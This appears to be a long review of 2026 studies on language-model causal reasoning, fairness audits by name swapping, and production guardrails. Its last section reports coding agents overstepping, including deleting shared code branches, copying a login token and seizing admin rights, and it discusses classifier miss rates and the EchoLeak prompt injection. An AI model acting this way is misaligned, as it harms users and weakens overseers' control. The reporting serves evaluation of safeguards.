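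Srivastava and colleagues offer the best reply to Wu's paper, although they do not address it directly. They argue that causal discovery needs outside knowledge as well as data, because different graphs can fit the same records, as in the hospital insurance example. When they used a language model's graph as the starting assumption for a standard statistical algorithm, the F1 score on the Alzheimer's graph rose to 0.67, higher than either method scored alone.

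Later work supports both sides. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that combining the two sources improved results, and that the gains were no larger on benchmarks a model could recognise. However, a language model also rated how recognisable the benchmarks were. *CauScientist* (2026) describes a system that uses statistics to check candidate graphs from both a model and an algorithm. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) agrees with Wu and colleagues, and presents a formal proof that the dominant training methods cannot overcome the limitation.

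Both camps reject using a language model alone. They disagree about cases where the data fit several causal graphs. In those cases, a company would be unwise to accept the model's choice of graph without an expert's review or an experiment.

### Estimating the size of an effect

Even a correct graph may not be enough for a decision. In the loan example, the outcome also depended on what share of a pay rise people save.

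In *Linear-LLM-SCM*, Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can supply the coefficients in causal equations. They used seven published causal graphs on subjects including household spending, food security and stocks. For each variable, they gave the model its direct causes, units and range, but no data, and asked for an equation. They ran each of four models 25 times per graph and compared the resulting coefficients with the published ones.

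No model was reliably best. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each came closest to the published coefficients on three graphs, and Llama 3.3 70B came closest on one. These three models gave different numbers on repeated runs, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but less accurate.

The researchers then made four versions of the spending graph, each with a false link added. The error of three models rose in every version. Gemini's rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99. GPT-5.4's error fell, but the model became slightly worse at ranking the effects by size in three of the four versions. A mistaken graph can therefore distort the estimates for correct links.

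Yamaoka and colleagues warn against using models this way for real clinical decisions. The same caution applies to business, because the published coefficients describe particular datasets. A model without access to an airline's records cannot be used to determine how strongly that airline's customers respond to refunds.

### Causal caution in practical advice

Sometimes the right answer is that the evidence doesn't show a cause. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested how often models withhold a causal conclusion in such cases. Its six scenarios describe companies that adopted generative AI. In one, consultants wrote reports 40% faster after adopting it, but the firm may have changed its workflow at the same time.

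In the first experiment, each scenario had an academic version, which asked the model to examine the data from a causal perspective, and a practical version, which asked for management advice. Okumura ran each version ten times on four models, for 480 responses. Claude Opus 4.7 scored each response from 0 to 3. A response counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific alternative explanation, such as another change made at the same time.

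The second experiment repeated the practical requests and followed each answer with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The table shows the number of cautious responses out of 60:

| Model | Academic question | Practical request | Repeat of practical request, before → after follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 10 | 11 → 56 |
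| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60 | 11 | 10 → 59 |
| GPT 5.5 | 60 | 10 | 8 → 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 4 | 4 → 44 |

Okumura concludes that the models can recognise weak causal evidence, but that pressure to be helpful suppresses their caution. The recovery after one neutral sentence is good evidence for the first claim.

The second part is less certain, because the two versions differ in more than their purpose. The paper's methods section describes their statistical content as identical, but five of the six practical requests in its appendix leave out the statistics. One contains only a statement that the company would like to adopt AI agents and a question about where to start. A prompt that contains no correlation gives a model little reason to warn that correlation is not causation.

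Only one practical request, the one about faster reports, kept its statistic, and the models were cautious in 34 of 40 responses to it. They were cautious in 1 of 200 responses in the other five scenarios. Okumura attributes the difference to wording, since the report request asked how to judge the matter and the others asked for a plan or a persuasive case. But the other five requests also lacked their statistics, which would explain the difference equally well. A better test would give the same statistics in both versions of each scenario and change only the request.

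The practical risk remains. One request was for advice on presenting AI to a management meeting as a way to cut staff, and none of the 40 responses included a specific reason to doubt that it would work. A company can easily add the follow-up question to its process.

But the study can't show whether that question also makes models doubt good evidence, because a causal conclusion was unjustified in all six scenarios. A model that always mentioned hidden factors would have scored perfectly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) calls doubting good evidence the "Skepticism Trap", and its benchmark distinguishes models that always refuse from those that refuse only when they should.

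### Current models on a fuller test

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested newer models for both kinds of mistake. Each task has a generated story, a table of data and a question, and the model can write and run code. The data and the graph determine the answer to some questions, but for others the correct response is that the answer can't be determined from them.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil type affects both irrigation and erosion, but nobody has measured it, so comparing irrigated fields with dry ones would mix the effect of irrigation with the effect of the soil. The subsidy provides some useful variation in irrigation, but without further assumptions it does not determine the average effect on erosion across all fields. A common mistake was to claim that such a variable is enough to determine that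 effect.

All twelve models read the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. This is easier than discovering a graph, because the story describes the links. The models differed more in judging what the graph allowed them to conclude. On a set of tasks modelled on real datasets, GPT-6 Astra got 96% of the yes-or-no and abstention decisions right, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5 and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a harder set, GPT-6 Astra scored 90% and Claude Fable 5.1 85%.

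Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models were also overconfident in their estimates, with 95% ranges that contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the range was too narrow. A manager who reads only the estimate would not notice this problem, but it matters when the manager uses the range to judge whether a policy is worth its cost.

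### Causely's causal layer for software faults

A company can connect a language model to software that contains a causal graph instead of relying on the model's own causal knowledge. Causely sells such a product for diagnosing faults in online services. The paper *Causely* (Dalal, Sara and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark of the product. All five authors have Causely email addresses.

The product keeps a live map of which services depend on which, and combines it with a library of common faults and their symptoms. It then looks for the fault that best explains the current symptoms, using

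score of a fault = P(fault) × P(symptom 1, given the fault) × P(symptom 2, given the fault) × …

Suppose the payment and checkout services of an online shop both report errors. In this invented example, a payment fault causes payment errors 95% of the time and checkout errors 90% of the time, while a checkout fault causes payment errors 5% of the time and checkout errors 95% of the time. The probability of seeing both errors is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 with a payment fault and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 with a checkout fault. If the two faults are equally common, the payment fault is 18 times as likely to be the cause. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given fault, the two errors occur independently.

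The researchers introduced one coding error into a demonstration shop made of 24 small services. The error made the payment service reject every transaction and disrupted three other services. They tested four agent configurations: Claude Code, Codex, HolmesGPT with a Claude model, and HolmesGPT with a Gemini model. Each answered six questions about the faulty shop and three about a healthy one, with and without Causely, for 72 runs in total.

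Dalal and colleagues wrote the pass-or-fail scoring rules before collecting the data. An agent passed a question about the cause if it identified the payment service, and a question about the impact if it named all three affected services and no others. In the healthy shop, the correct answer was that nothing was wrong. The paper does not say who scored the answers or whether the scorers knew which agents had used Causely.

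| Type of question | Correct without Causely | Correct with Causely |
|---|---|---|
| Health of the system | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Impact | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Root cause | 9 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Whether a restart is safe | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The advertised rise in root-cause accuracy from 75% to 100% is therefore a difference of three answers out of 12. If Causely made no difference, all three mistakes would fall in the group without it about 11% of the time. Even if the runs were independent, 12 correct answers out of 12 would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 22%. The abstract presents the rise as a result for the faulty shop, but the percentages include questions about the healthy one. On the faulty shop alone, correct answers of all types rose from 21 to 24 out of 24.

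The time savings were more consistent. With the fault present, every configuration became 35% to 83% faster, with an average of 63%. The agents also made 78% fewer tool calls. These figures leave out the work Causely does in advance to build its map, and the cost figures leave out its licence fee.

The results for the healthy shop may be the most useful. Two of the questions falsely suggested that there were checkout errors. Without Causely, Codex and one version of HolmesGPT each reported a non-existent incident in two of three answers. Codex blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier. With Causely, Codex made one such mistake and HolmesGPT made none, probably because the agents could look up a clear statement that there was no active fault.

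However, the benchmark doesn't isolate the value of the agents' causal reasoning. Causely gave the agents a map of the system, its current symptoms and a list of likely root causes, so an agent could pass some questions by repeating the product's diagnosis. Testing agents with the map alone would show how much Causely's causal analysis adds. The agents also ran on cheaper models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and stronger models might need less help. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one type of fault, in a small system.

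### When people disagree about the graph

Causely works in a favourable setting for causal models. Engineers can trace requests from one service to another, and in the benchmark they knew the true cause because they had introduced it. causaLens's verifier has a similar advantage because the company writes the rules that the verifier checks.

Businesses seldom have this certainty about customers, prices or staff. Even specialists can disagree about a causal graph. Five experts helped build the Alzheimer's graph that Srivastava and colleagues used, and their individual versions differed so much that the final graph kept any link supported by at least two of them. Nobody knew the full structure of another graph, about bus delays in Sweden, so experts could only list some links that must exist and some that must not.

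Suppose an airline finds that 40% of customers who received a goodwill refund booked again, compared with 25% of those it refused. If the refunds caused the difference, refunding another 1,000 customers would produce about 150 extra bookings. If staff mostly gave refunds to frequent flyers, who would have returned anyway, the additional refunds might produce none. A causal layer would report 150 or zero depending on which explanation its causal graph represented. An agent could retrieve either figure quickly and repeat it consistently, so the improvements that Causely measured would not show whether the graph was correct.

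Until the airline tests this by granting some borderline refunds at random, staff can run the calculation with both graphs and see whether the decision changes.

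## Counterfactual audits of decisions about people

An auditor who suspects that a hiring model treats men and women differently can't assign applicants' gender at random, but can change the information in their files. In a counterfactual audit, the auditor copies a file, such as a job application, changes only a name, a pronoun or another marker, and compares the model's decisions on the two versions. Social scientists have tested employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years, in what they call correspondence experiments.

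### Counting changed decisions

For yes-or-no decisions, a simple measure is the counterfactual flip rate. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, define it as the share of pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose a model screens ten applications, each once with a woman's name and once with a man's (the figures are invented):

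| Number of applications | Decision with a woman's name | Decision with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Interview | Interview |
| 3 | Reject | Reject |
| 2 | Interview | Reject |
| 1 | Reject | Interview |

The decision changes in three of the ten pairs, so the flip rate is 30%. The model invites six of the women and five of the men. The gap is only 10 percentage points because the flip in a man's favour offsets one of the two in a woman's favour. An auditor needs the gap to see which group gains overall and the flip rate to see how many individual decisions depended on the name.

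When each file has more than two versions, the flip rate averages over every pair of versions, which can hide harm to one group. Six ethnic groups make 15 pairs, and each group appears in five of them. A model that changed its answer for one group in 15% of files, and treated the other five groups alike, would have a flip rate of 5%.

Some decisions flip only because the model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor also has to run unchanged files several times and count how often the answers differ.

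### Eight versions of each teacher

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues adapted the correspondence experiment to job applications in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), after a few researchers had already tried such tests on language models. Through a public records request, they obtained applications for teaching posts in a Texas school district, 801 of which included both a résumé and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use algorithms to assess applicants, so they built their own screening system. A model received the job requirements, résumé and interview transcript, then summarised the candidate and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

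They first compared the scores of the actual applicants. GPT-3.5 gave the top score more often to women than to men, and more often to Black and Hispanic applicants than to White ones, though the estimates were imprecise. When the researchers also counted a score of 4 as a pass, White applicants passed more often. Such comparisons can't show whether the model was biased or the groups had different qualifications.

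The team therefore made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed names, titles and pronouns, choosing from twenty names per group. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black college could have contradicted the new identity. As a check, they prompted the models for each applicant's race and gender. In most cases the outputs matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

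Across eight models, the versions with women's names scored moderately higher than those with men's. Asian, Black and Hispanic versions generally scored moderately higher than White ones, though the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions, added a reminder about anti-discrimination guidelines, left out the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. A later version of the study found the same pattern across 11 models, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

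Gaebler and colleagues note that some other audits of language models found disparities in the opposite direction. Their result is good evidence that names and pronouns affected scores in this task, but a bank or hospital could not even use it to predict which group its own system would favour.

### Scoring contact-centre staff

Contact centres increasingly use language models to score their employees' calls, and the scores can affect pay and promotion. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues at Observe.AI tested 18 models on 3,000 real transcripts. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers varied 13 kinds of detail that should not affect the answers.

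Flip rates ranged from 5.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13.0% for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. The averages across models also depended on the detail:

| What changed | Average flip rate |
|---|---|
| Name suggesting a different ethnicity | 6.0% |
| Name plus cues in speech, such as a few Spanish words | 9.7% |
| Name and pronouns suggesting a different gender | 6.8% |
| Formal or casual phrasing | 7.1% |
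| Description of the customer, such as "VIP" | 9.6% |
| The employee's past scores | 9.0% |
| Notes from earlier coaching | 16.4% |

The largest effect came from information that a company might add to help the model. For example, a note that an employee "needs more empathy" can change the verdict on a new call. A company can prevent this by leaving such notes out of the prompt, which is easier than removing a model's reactions to names. Telling models to be fair had mixed results across eight models, ranging from a 4.2 percentage point fall in the flip rate to a 0.3 point rise.

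The paper treats flips beyond the models' ordinary randomness as unfairness. That is reasonable for Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers changed in 1.3% of repeat runs. But DeepSeek-R1 had a flip rate of 10.9%, and its answers changed in 9.0% of repeat runs, so randomness could explain most of its flips.

A model may also change its answer in response to any small edit, which repeat runs can't detect. Claude 3.5 Haiku always gave the same answer to an unchanged transcript and still had a flip rate of 10.6%. It might also have changed some answers if the researchers had replaced one White man's name with another. A test with such neutral swaps would show how many of the flips depend on ethnicity or gender. This test is needed more for cues in speech, because they alter more of the text. The researchers discarded about 20% of the altered transcripts for ethnicity and religion because an automatic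 check found that their meaning had changed.

Accuracy did not reliably predict consistency. One version of GPT-5 mini was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o (81% against 83%) but had a lower flip rate (6.3% against 8.5%).

### How the test affects the verdict

Huang, Shamim and colleagues, in *Beyond the Binary*, show how much auditors' conclusions can depend on which versions of a case they test. They gave six models 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, each with a photograph and details of the vehicle. They set the gender field to "male", "female", "non-binary" or "not specified", and presented each claim with and without the claimant's name, and with and without a written account of the accident. This made 16 versions of each claim and 133,248 assessments in total.

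When the prompt contained both the name and the account, none of the six models gave men and women significantly different payouts, eligibility decisions or assessments of damage severity, so an auditor who ran only that comparison would have passed them all. Across the whole experiment, nine of 432 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple tests. Seven of the nine came from GPT-4o, and eight involved claimants whose gender was non-binary or not specified.

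For example, when GPT-4o received the name but not the account, it proposed $288 more for claimants of unspecified gender than for women. When it received the account but not the name, that difference was no longer significant, but it proposed $236 more for non-binary claimants than for men. When it received neither, there were no significant differences.

Huang and colleagues conclude that bias depends on what else is in the prompt, but the names could explain some of the results more simply. Each gender had only one name: James, Mary, Alex or, for unspecified gender, Taylor. Every result in favour of unspecified gender came from prompts that included the name, so the models may have been reacting to "Taylor". Using many names for each group, as in the hiring audit, would help to separate the effect of gender from the effect of a particular name.

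GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had one significant result each, and these could be due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple tests separately within 18 sets of comparisons. Even if no model were biased, each set would have up to a 5% chance of producing a false finding, so about one of the 18 might do so.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) has a more serious problem with multiple comparisons. The study put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, pairing each question with eight self-descriptions, such as a younger male immigrant professional. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", with younger men than with older women born in the US.

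The gap was at most about half a word per 150-word answer. It was among the largest of 28 comparisons, and its p-value of 0.012 is well above the 0.002 threshold that a simple correction for that many comparisons would set. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. Age can also be relevant to career advice, so a different answer to a younger person is not necessarily unfair.

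The form of the decision can affect an audit's result as much as the wording of the prompt. Suppose a model slightly favors one of two versions of an application. If it rates each version from 1 to 5, both may get a 4, and the audit shows no difference. If it has to choose between them, the same version may win every time, and the audit shows a large difference. A company that interviews everyone who scores at least 4 should therefore test ratings, while one that interviews the top ten applicants should test rankings.

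### What a name swap misses

A biased system can pass a name-swap test. If the software deletes names and pronouns before the model sees an application, swapping them cannot change the result, but the model could still react to other signs of gender or race, such as a hobby or a way of speaking. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious markers from the real applications, the gaps in selection rates between groups changed little. Applicants' race and gender could still be predicted from the remaining text.

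Gender can also affect a score through qualifications, for instance if women in an occupation have fewer years of experience on average. To separate these routes, Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, created 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They used US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. They then divided the total effect of gender into three path-specific effects:

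total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The qualifications are education and work experience. The proxies are names and home states, which carry information about gender or race but little about ability. The direct effect is the change in the average score if gender changed from female to male while qualifications and proxies stayed as they would be for women.

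Suppose a model scores résumés with photographs, and its scores contain the following differences (the figures are invented):

| Path | Average effect of being a man rather than a woman |
|---|---|
| Two more years of experience, at 2 points a year | +4 points |
| A man's name | −3 points |
| A man's face in the photograph (direct effect) | −1 point |
| Total | 0 |

An auditor who compared average scores would find no gap, while one who swapped only the names would find a 3-point advantage for women. Both measurements would be correct, but neither auditor would detect the 4 points from experience.

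Yu and colleagues base the distinction on US employment law, under which an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it comes from job-related criteria. Deciding whether a qualification is fair still requires judgement. For example, a candidate may have two fewer years of experience because they were raising children.

The team tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute (gender or race). In 53 of them, both qualifications and proxies had significant effects. In 6, the direct and indirect effects had opposite signs and the total effect was close to zero, as in the invented example. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

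One result suggests the method may not separate the paths cleanly. The researchers found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without photographs, although the résumés did not state gender or race. They explain that models can infer these attributes from details such as names, but by their own definition, an effect through a name belongs to the proxy path. If gender affects a résumé only through the listed qualifications and proxies, and the model sees only the résumé, the direct effect should be zero.

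The estimation method may be responsible. To get stable estimates, the researchers merged values of variables that had many categories. If they merged first names, any effect of differences within a merged group could show up as a direct effect. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method can recover a known bias built into a model. Until someone does, the evidence that several paths contribute is stronger than the evidence about how much each contributes.

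### When a changed decision is warranted

Even a correctly measured effect doesn't show whether a model made a mistake. A patient's neighbourhood may be associated with race and also help predict health. If a model changes its decision when the neighbourhood changes, it may be giving neighbourhood too much weight, too little or the right amount.

Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this with simulated patients in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. Each prompt described two patients, and the model chose which should have priority. Some fields were proxies, meaning their values tended to be higher in one of two groups that the prompt never mentioned. The researchers replaced one patient's proxy values with those the same patient would have had in the other group, then measured the change in how often the model chose that patient.

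Because they wrote the rule for the patients' true risk, they could also calculate how much the choice should have changed. In some tests they showed the model 80 example patients, and the standard was a simple statistical model fitted to the same examples. The changes below are in percentage points:

| Model and fields | Warranted change | Model's change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fields that predict nothing | 0 | 24 | Over-reliance |
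| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fields that predict risk | 23 | 21 | About right |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, predictive fields with neighbourhood and job names | 10 to 14 | 10 to 12 less than warranted | Under-reliance |

DeepSeek's two results would look nearly the same in an ordinary audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 might pass in the last row because its decisions barely changed, even though it was neglecting useful information. The variable names probably contributed to that result. A higher "community health index" suggests less need, but the prompt stated that higher values meant greater severity.

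DeepSeek's good result in the second row is also partly a coincidence, because a model that always responds by about 20 points will be right whenever 20 points is warranted. The models hardly adjusted as the fields became more predictive. For three of the four models together, a 10-point rise in the warranted change raised the actual change by about half a point.

Part of the models' over-reliance on the fields came from how the prompt displayed them. Wu and Xiao took fields that predicted nothing and showed the same categories either as levels 1 to 4 or as arbitrary two-letter codes. The levels changed Qwen3.7-max's choices by 27 points and the codes by 10. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the levels changed choices by 9 points and the codes by −1.5. A company could run the same comparison on an income band or a credit tier without retraining the model.

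The measurements also depended on how the audit was set up. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, leaving all the proxies out of the prompt understated their effect by about 14 points, and using different field names understated it by about 8.

A company would find the warranted change harder to calculate. A lender, for example, knows which borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it refused would have. Even an accurate figure would resolve only a statistical question. Wu and Xiao do not claim that using a predictive field is lawful or fair, and a company may have to ignore such a field even if its decisions become less accurate.

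### Whether anyone can change a person's race

These audits try to determine what would have happened if an applicant's race or gender had been different, and some scholars doubt that this question makes sense. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that a cause has to be something one could, in principle, do to a person. On this view, race and sex are attributes and have no causal effects of their own.

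James Greiner and Donald Rubin replied in 2011 that researchers can study perceived race or sex instead. An employer reacts to what an application suggests about the applicant, which a researcher can change. This reply works especially well for language models, because a model given only the file has no other information about the applicant. The hiring audit also checked which race and gender the models inferred.

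Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a different objection in 2020. They argue that social facts such as a person's education, work and treatment by others are part of what sex is, rather than separate effects of it. If so, nobody can change sex and hold everything else fixed. In the teachers' applications, for example, a degree from a women's college was both a qualification and a sign of gender. The researchers had to decide whether to keep it, and they replaced it. Another team might have kept it and so made a different comparison under the same name.

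One answer is to make a smaller claim. In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed treating race as a bundle of elements, such as names, dialect and neighbourhood, and studying those that can change. The contact-centre results support this approach, since a name alone had a smaller effect than a name combined with speech cues. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues also limit their claim, describing their test as a measure of consistency under controlled changes, not as a formal causal property.

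This answer is enough for a name swap, provided the auditor reports which details changed. It helps less with path-specific effects, which depend on what qualifications a woman would have had as a man. Wu and Xiao can answer the equivalent question exactly because they wrote the equations that generated their simulated patients. Yu and colleagues must estimate the answer from population data and assumptions about what gender affects.

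### What an audit can certify

Suppose a company runs its hiring system twice on each of 800 applications, once with a man's name and once with a woman's name, and no decision changes. Using the formula for tests without failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 0.4%. This result applies only to the names it used, the current prompt and model, and applicants like those in the test. If the company starts adding interview notes to the prompt, it needs a new test.

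The hiring researchers built their own screening system, the insurance team used a public set of claims, and the contact-centre team gave 18 general models the same instructions, so none of these studies certifies a system in use. A company has to test its complete system, including any software that removes names, and compare the actual decisions, such as who gets an interview.

A failed test can be more informative than a passed one. If swapping a man's name for a woman's changes decisions more often than swapping in another man's name or rerunning the same file, gender markers are affecting the results. Few employers could justify that, so the company can act without determining the right score.

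A hiring model can pass a name-swapping audit and still give too much weight to unbroken employment, because changing the name does not change the work history. Women who took time off to raise children will then lose interviews. To find out how much weight unbroken employment deserves, the company needs evidence of how well people with and without career breaks do the job.

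## Evidence from systems in use

Most of the tests so far used cases assembled by researchers. Live traffic differs from these cases in what people ask, how often they break the rules and how they react to a block. Some companies now publish error rates from guardrails in use, and some failures are publicly documented.

### Error rates on live traffic

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Uber runs on its customer-facing AI agents. A language model first uses each agent's code to draft a list of the kinds of request the agent should handle. The guardrail then runs in shadow mode, judging live traffic without blocking anything, while the team adds legitimate requests that the list left out. Once the guardrail starts enforcing its decisions, it checks every request before the agent sees it and every reply before the customer sees it.

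Customers wait while these checks run, so Uber wants 90% of them to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet that limit because each request had to leave Uber's servers. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model that uses about a tenth of its 30 billion parameters at a time. The model approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests in samples reflecting production traffic, while the smallest model tested approved 49% to 67%. In load tests on a single chip, 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays.

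Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a "false-allow" rate below 2% in production, without giving the number of cases or the period. The false-allow rate is hard to interpret because it is lower than their test results. In their benchmark, the guardrail let through 4.7% of forbidden messages, and when they were choosing a model, the one they deployed approved 15% of a set of attacks. Real violations may be easier to spot than the test cases, or the production figure may be a share of all requests rather than of forbidden ones. If 500 of 10,000 requests were forbidden and the guardrail missed 15% of them, the 75 misses would be 0.75% of all requests.

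The false-block rate may also omit legitimate prompts rejected for their length. To keep checks fast, the system rejects any prompt above a length limit before the model processes it, and it rejected 2.1% of 23,738 production prompts this way. If most of those came from customers with legitimate questions, counting them would push the false-block rate above 1%.

Uber's method for finding guardrail errors is sounder than counting blocks. Pal and colleagues warn that block rates by themselves are not error rates. In Uber's method, a stronger model judges each sampled conversation without seeing the guardrail's decision. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree. They also review a sample of the cases where the two agree, because two language models can make the same mistake.

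Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, rather than the user, decides whether a risky action can go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. However, wrongly blocked harmless actions could produce the same figure. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 of them would have about a 10% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

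The 0.4% figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports tests of the first version on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second stage that reasons before deciding cleared most of them. The second stage also cleared some dangerous actions, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

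With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

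BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, reports that an outside stress test found far more misses. The testers gave the agent deliberately varied instructions for tasks such as deleting old files, and auto mode let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions, or 81%. A language model did most of the labelling, so the exact figure is uncertain. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows some actions, such as editing files inside the project, without running it. Testing the classifier alone would not count those misses.

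### How companies find out about misses

Between April and June 2026, the Chinese security company Sangfor had to extend a guardrail already in use by its customers to 15 more types of threat. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system retrained the guardrail to handle 14 of them, and staff took over the remaining one. A typical update took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did the work.

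For six of these threats, the team built tests mainly from production traffic. The guardrail's F1 scores on these tests ranged from 22 to 84 in March and from 96 to 99 after the updates. The March version had scored between 77 and 94 on six public benchmarks, so a customer who relied on those benchmarks would have had little warning that it handled some of these threats poorly.

Sangfor learned of some gaps from customers. For example, a bank noticed that the guardrail was letting through requests for help with gambling. The company also searches live traffic for unfamiliar topics, but it sends a group of similar conversations to staff only when the group contains at least 30, so rarer kinds of misuse could go unnoticed for longer. The published scores therefore cover known threats and give no estimate of how many others remain undetected.

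A much smaller report explains its errors in more detail. Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, tested a check on draft emails in a prototype at the software company EPAM. The check looks for fixed patterns, such as card numbers and forbidden promises. On 29 drafts it had a precision of 0.733, a recall of 0.688 and a false-block rate of 0.308. Those rates correspond to the following counts:

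| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that broke a rule (16) | 11 | 5 |
| Acceptable drafts (13) | 4 | 9 |

All five misses were violations in an unexpected form, such as a promise of reimbursement in words that were not on the list. All four false blocks involved harmless numbers that looked sensitive, such as a 16-digit order reference that the check misidentified as a card number. The team wrote many of the drafts to defeat the check, so these error rates do not predict its performance on ordinary email. The two kinds of error appear to need different repairs, since adding phrases to the list would reduce the misses but not the false blocks.

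### Failures on the public record

Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error because Jake Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the reply and sent it to the airline. The reply had linked to the page with the correct policy. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.

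A grounding check that compared the chatbot's reply with the linked page would have been the most relevant control. It is unknown whether Air Canada had one, or how many other customers received the same advice. It is also unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. If its replies were scripted, an employee could have corrected the sentence without a guardrail.

EchoLeak was a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works with a company's emails and documents. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes it as a command injection that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network. The attack required no action from the victim. The Decoder reports that the security company Aim Security warned Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and the full repair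 took five months.

The relevant controls would have been a filter for indirect prompt injection and a restriction on where Copilot could send data. The record's short description does not identify which filters Copilot had or why they failed. Microsoft said no customers were affected, and the record lists exploitation as "none". That entry reflects what the US cybersecurity agency knew in June 2025, so it cannot rule out an undetected attack.

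Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in May, describes another flaw that could expose Copilot data. Two flaws a year apart are not enough to tell whether Copilot became safer, because the advisories do not include the number of attacks that its filters stopped.

Anthropic has reported incidents from its own offices. Before auto mode existed, one agent misread an instruction and deleted shared branches of code, and another copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. At the time, Claude Code asked users for permission by default. Anthropic does not state whether employees approved these actions or had turned the prompts off, so the incidents could reflect careless review or no review.

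Later, auto mode's classifier stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload failed. It also blocked deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips, and stopped an agent from taking full administrative control when asked to set up read-only billing access. It is unknown how many similar actions the classifier allowed, or whether an employee would have refused these three anyway. Anthropic chose the examples for a post announcing that auto mode would become the default.

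Customers or security researchers usually report failures, while a successful block leaves no victim to report it and becomes known only if the company publishes it. Neither kind of report gives the number of conversations in which something could have gone wrong, so a company cannot calculate a failure rate from them.

### Having a control and using it

Surveys can estimate how many firms have guardrails, but a firm that answers yes may not be using the control as intended. Claude Code users, for example, approve 97% of its permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about 48% of people who used the command-line version had written standing rules that allowed any command or were nearly as broad. A company could truthfully report in a survey that its coding agents require human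 approval while much of their work went ahead without it.

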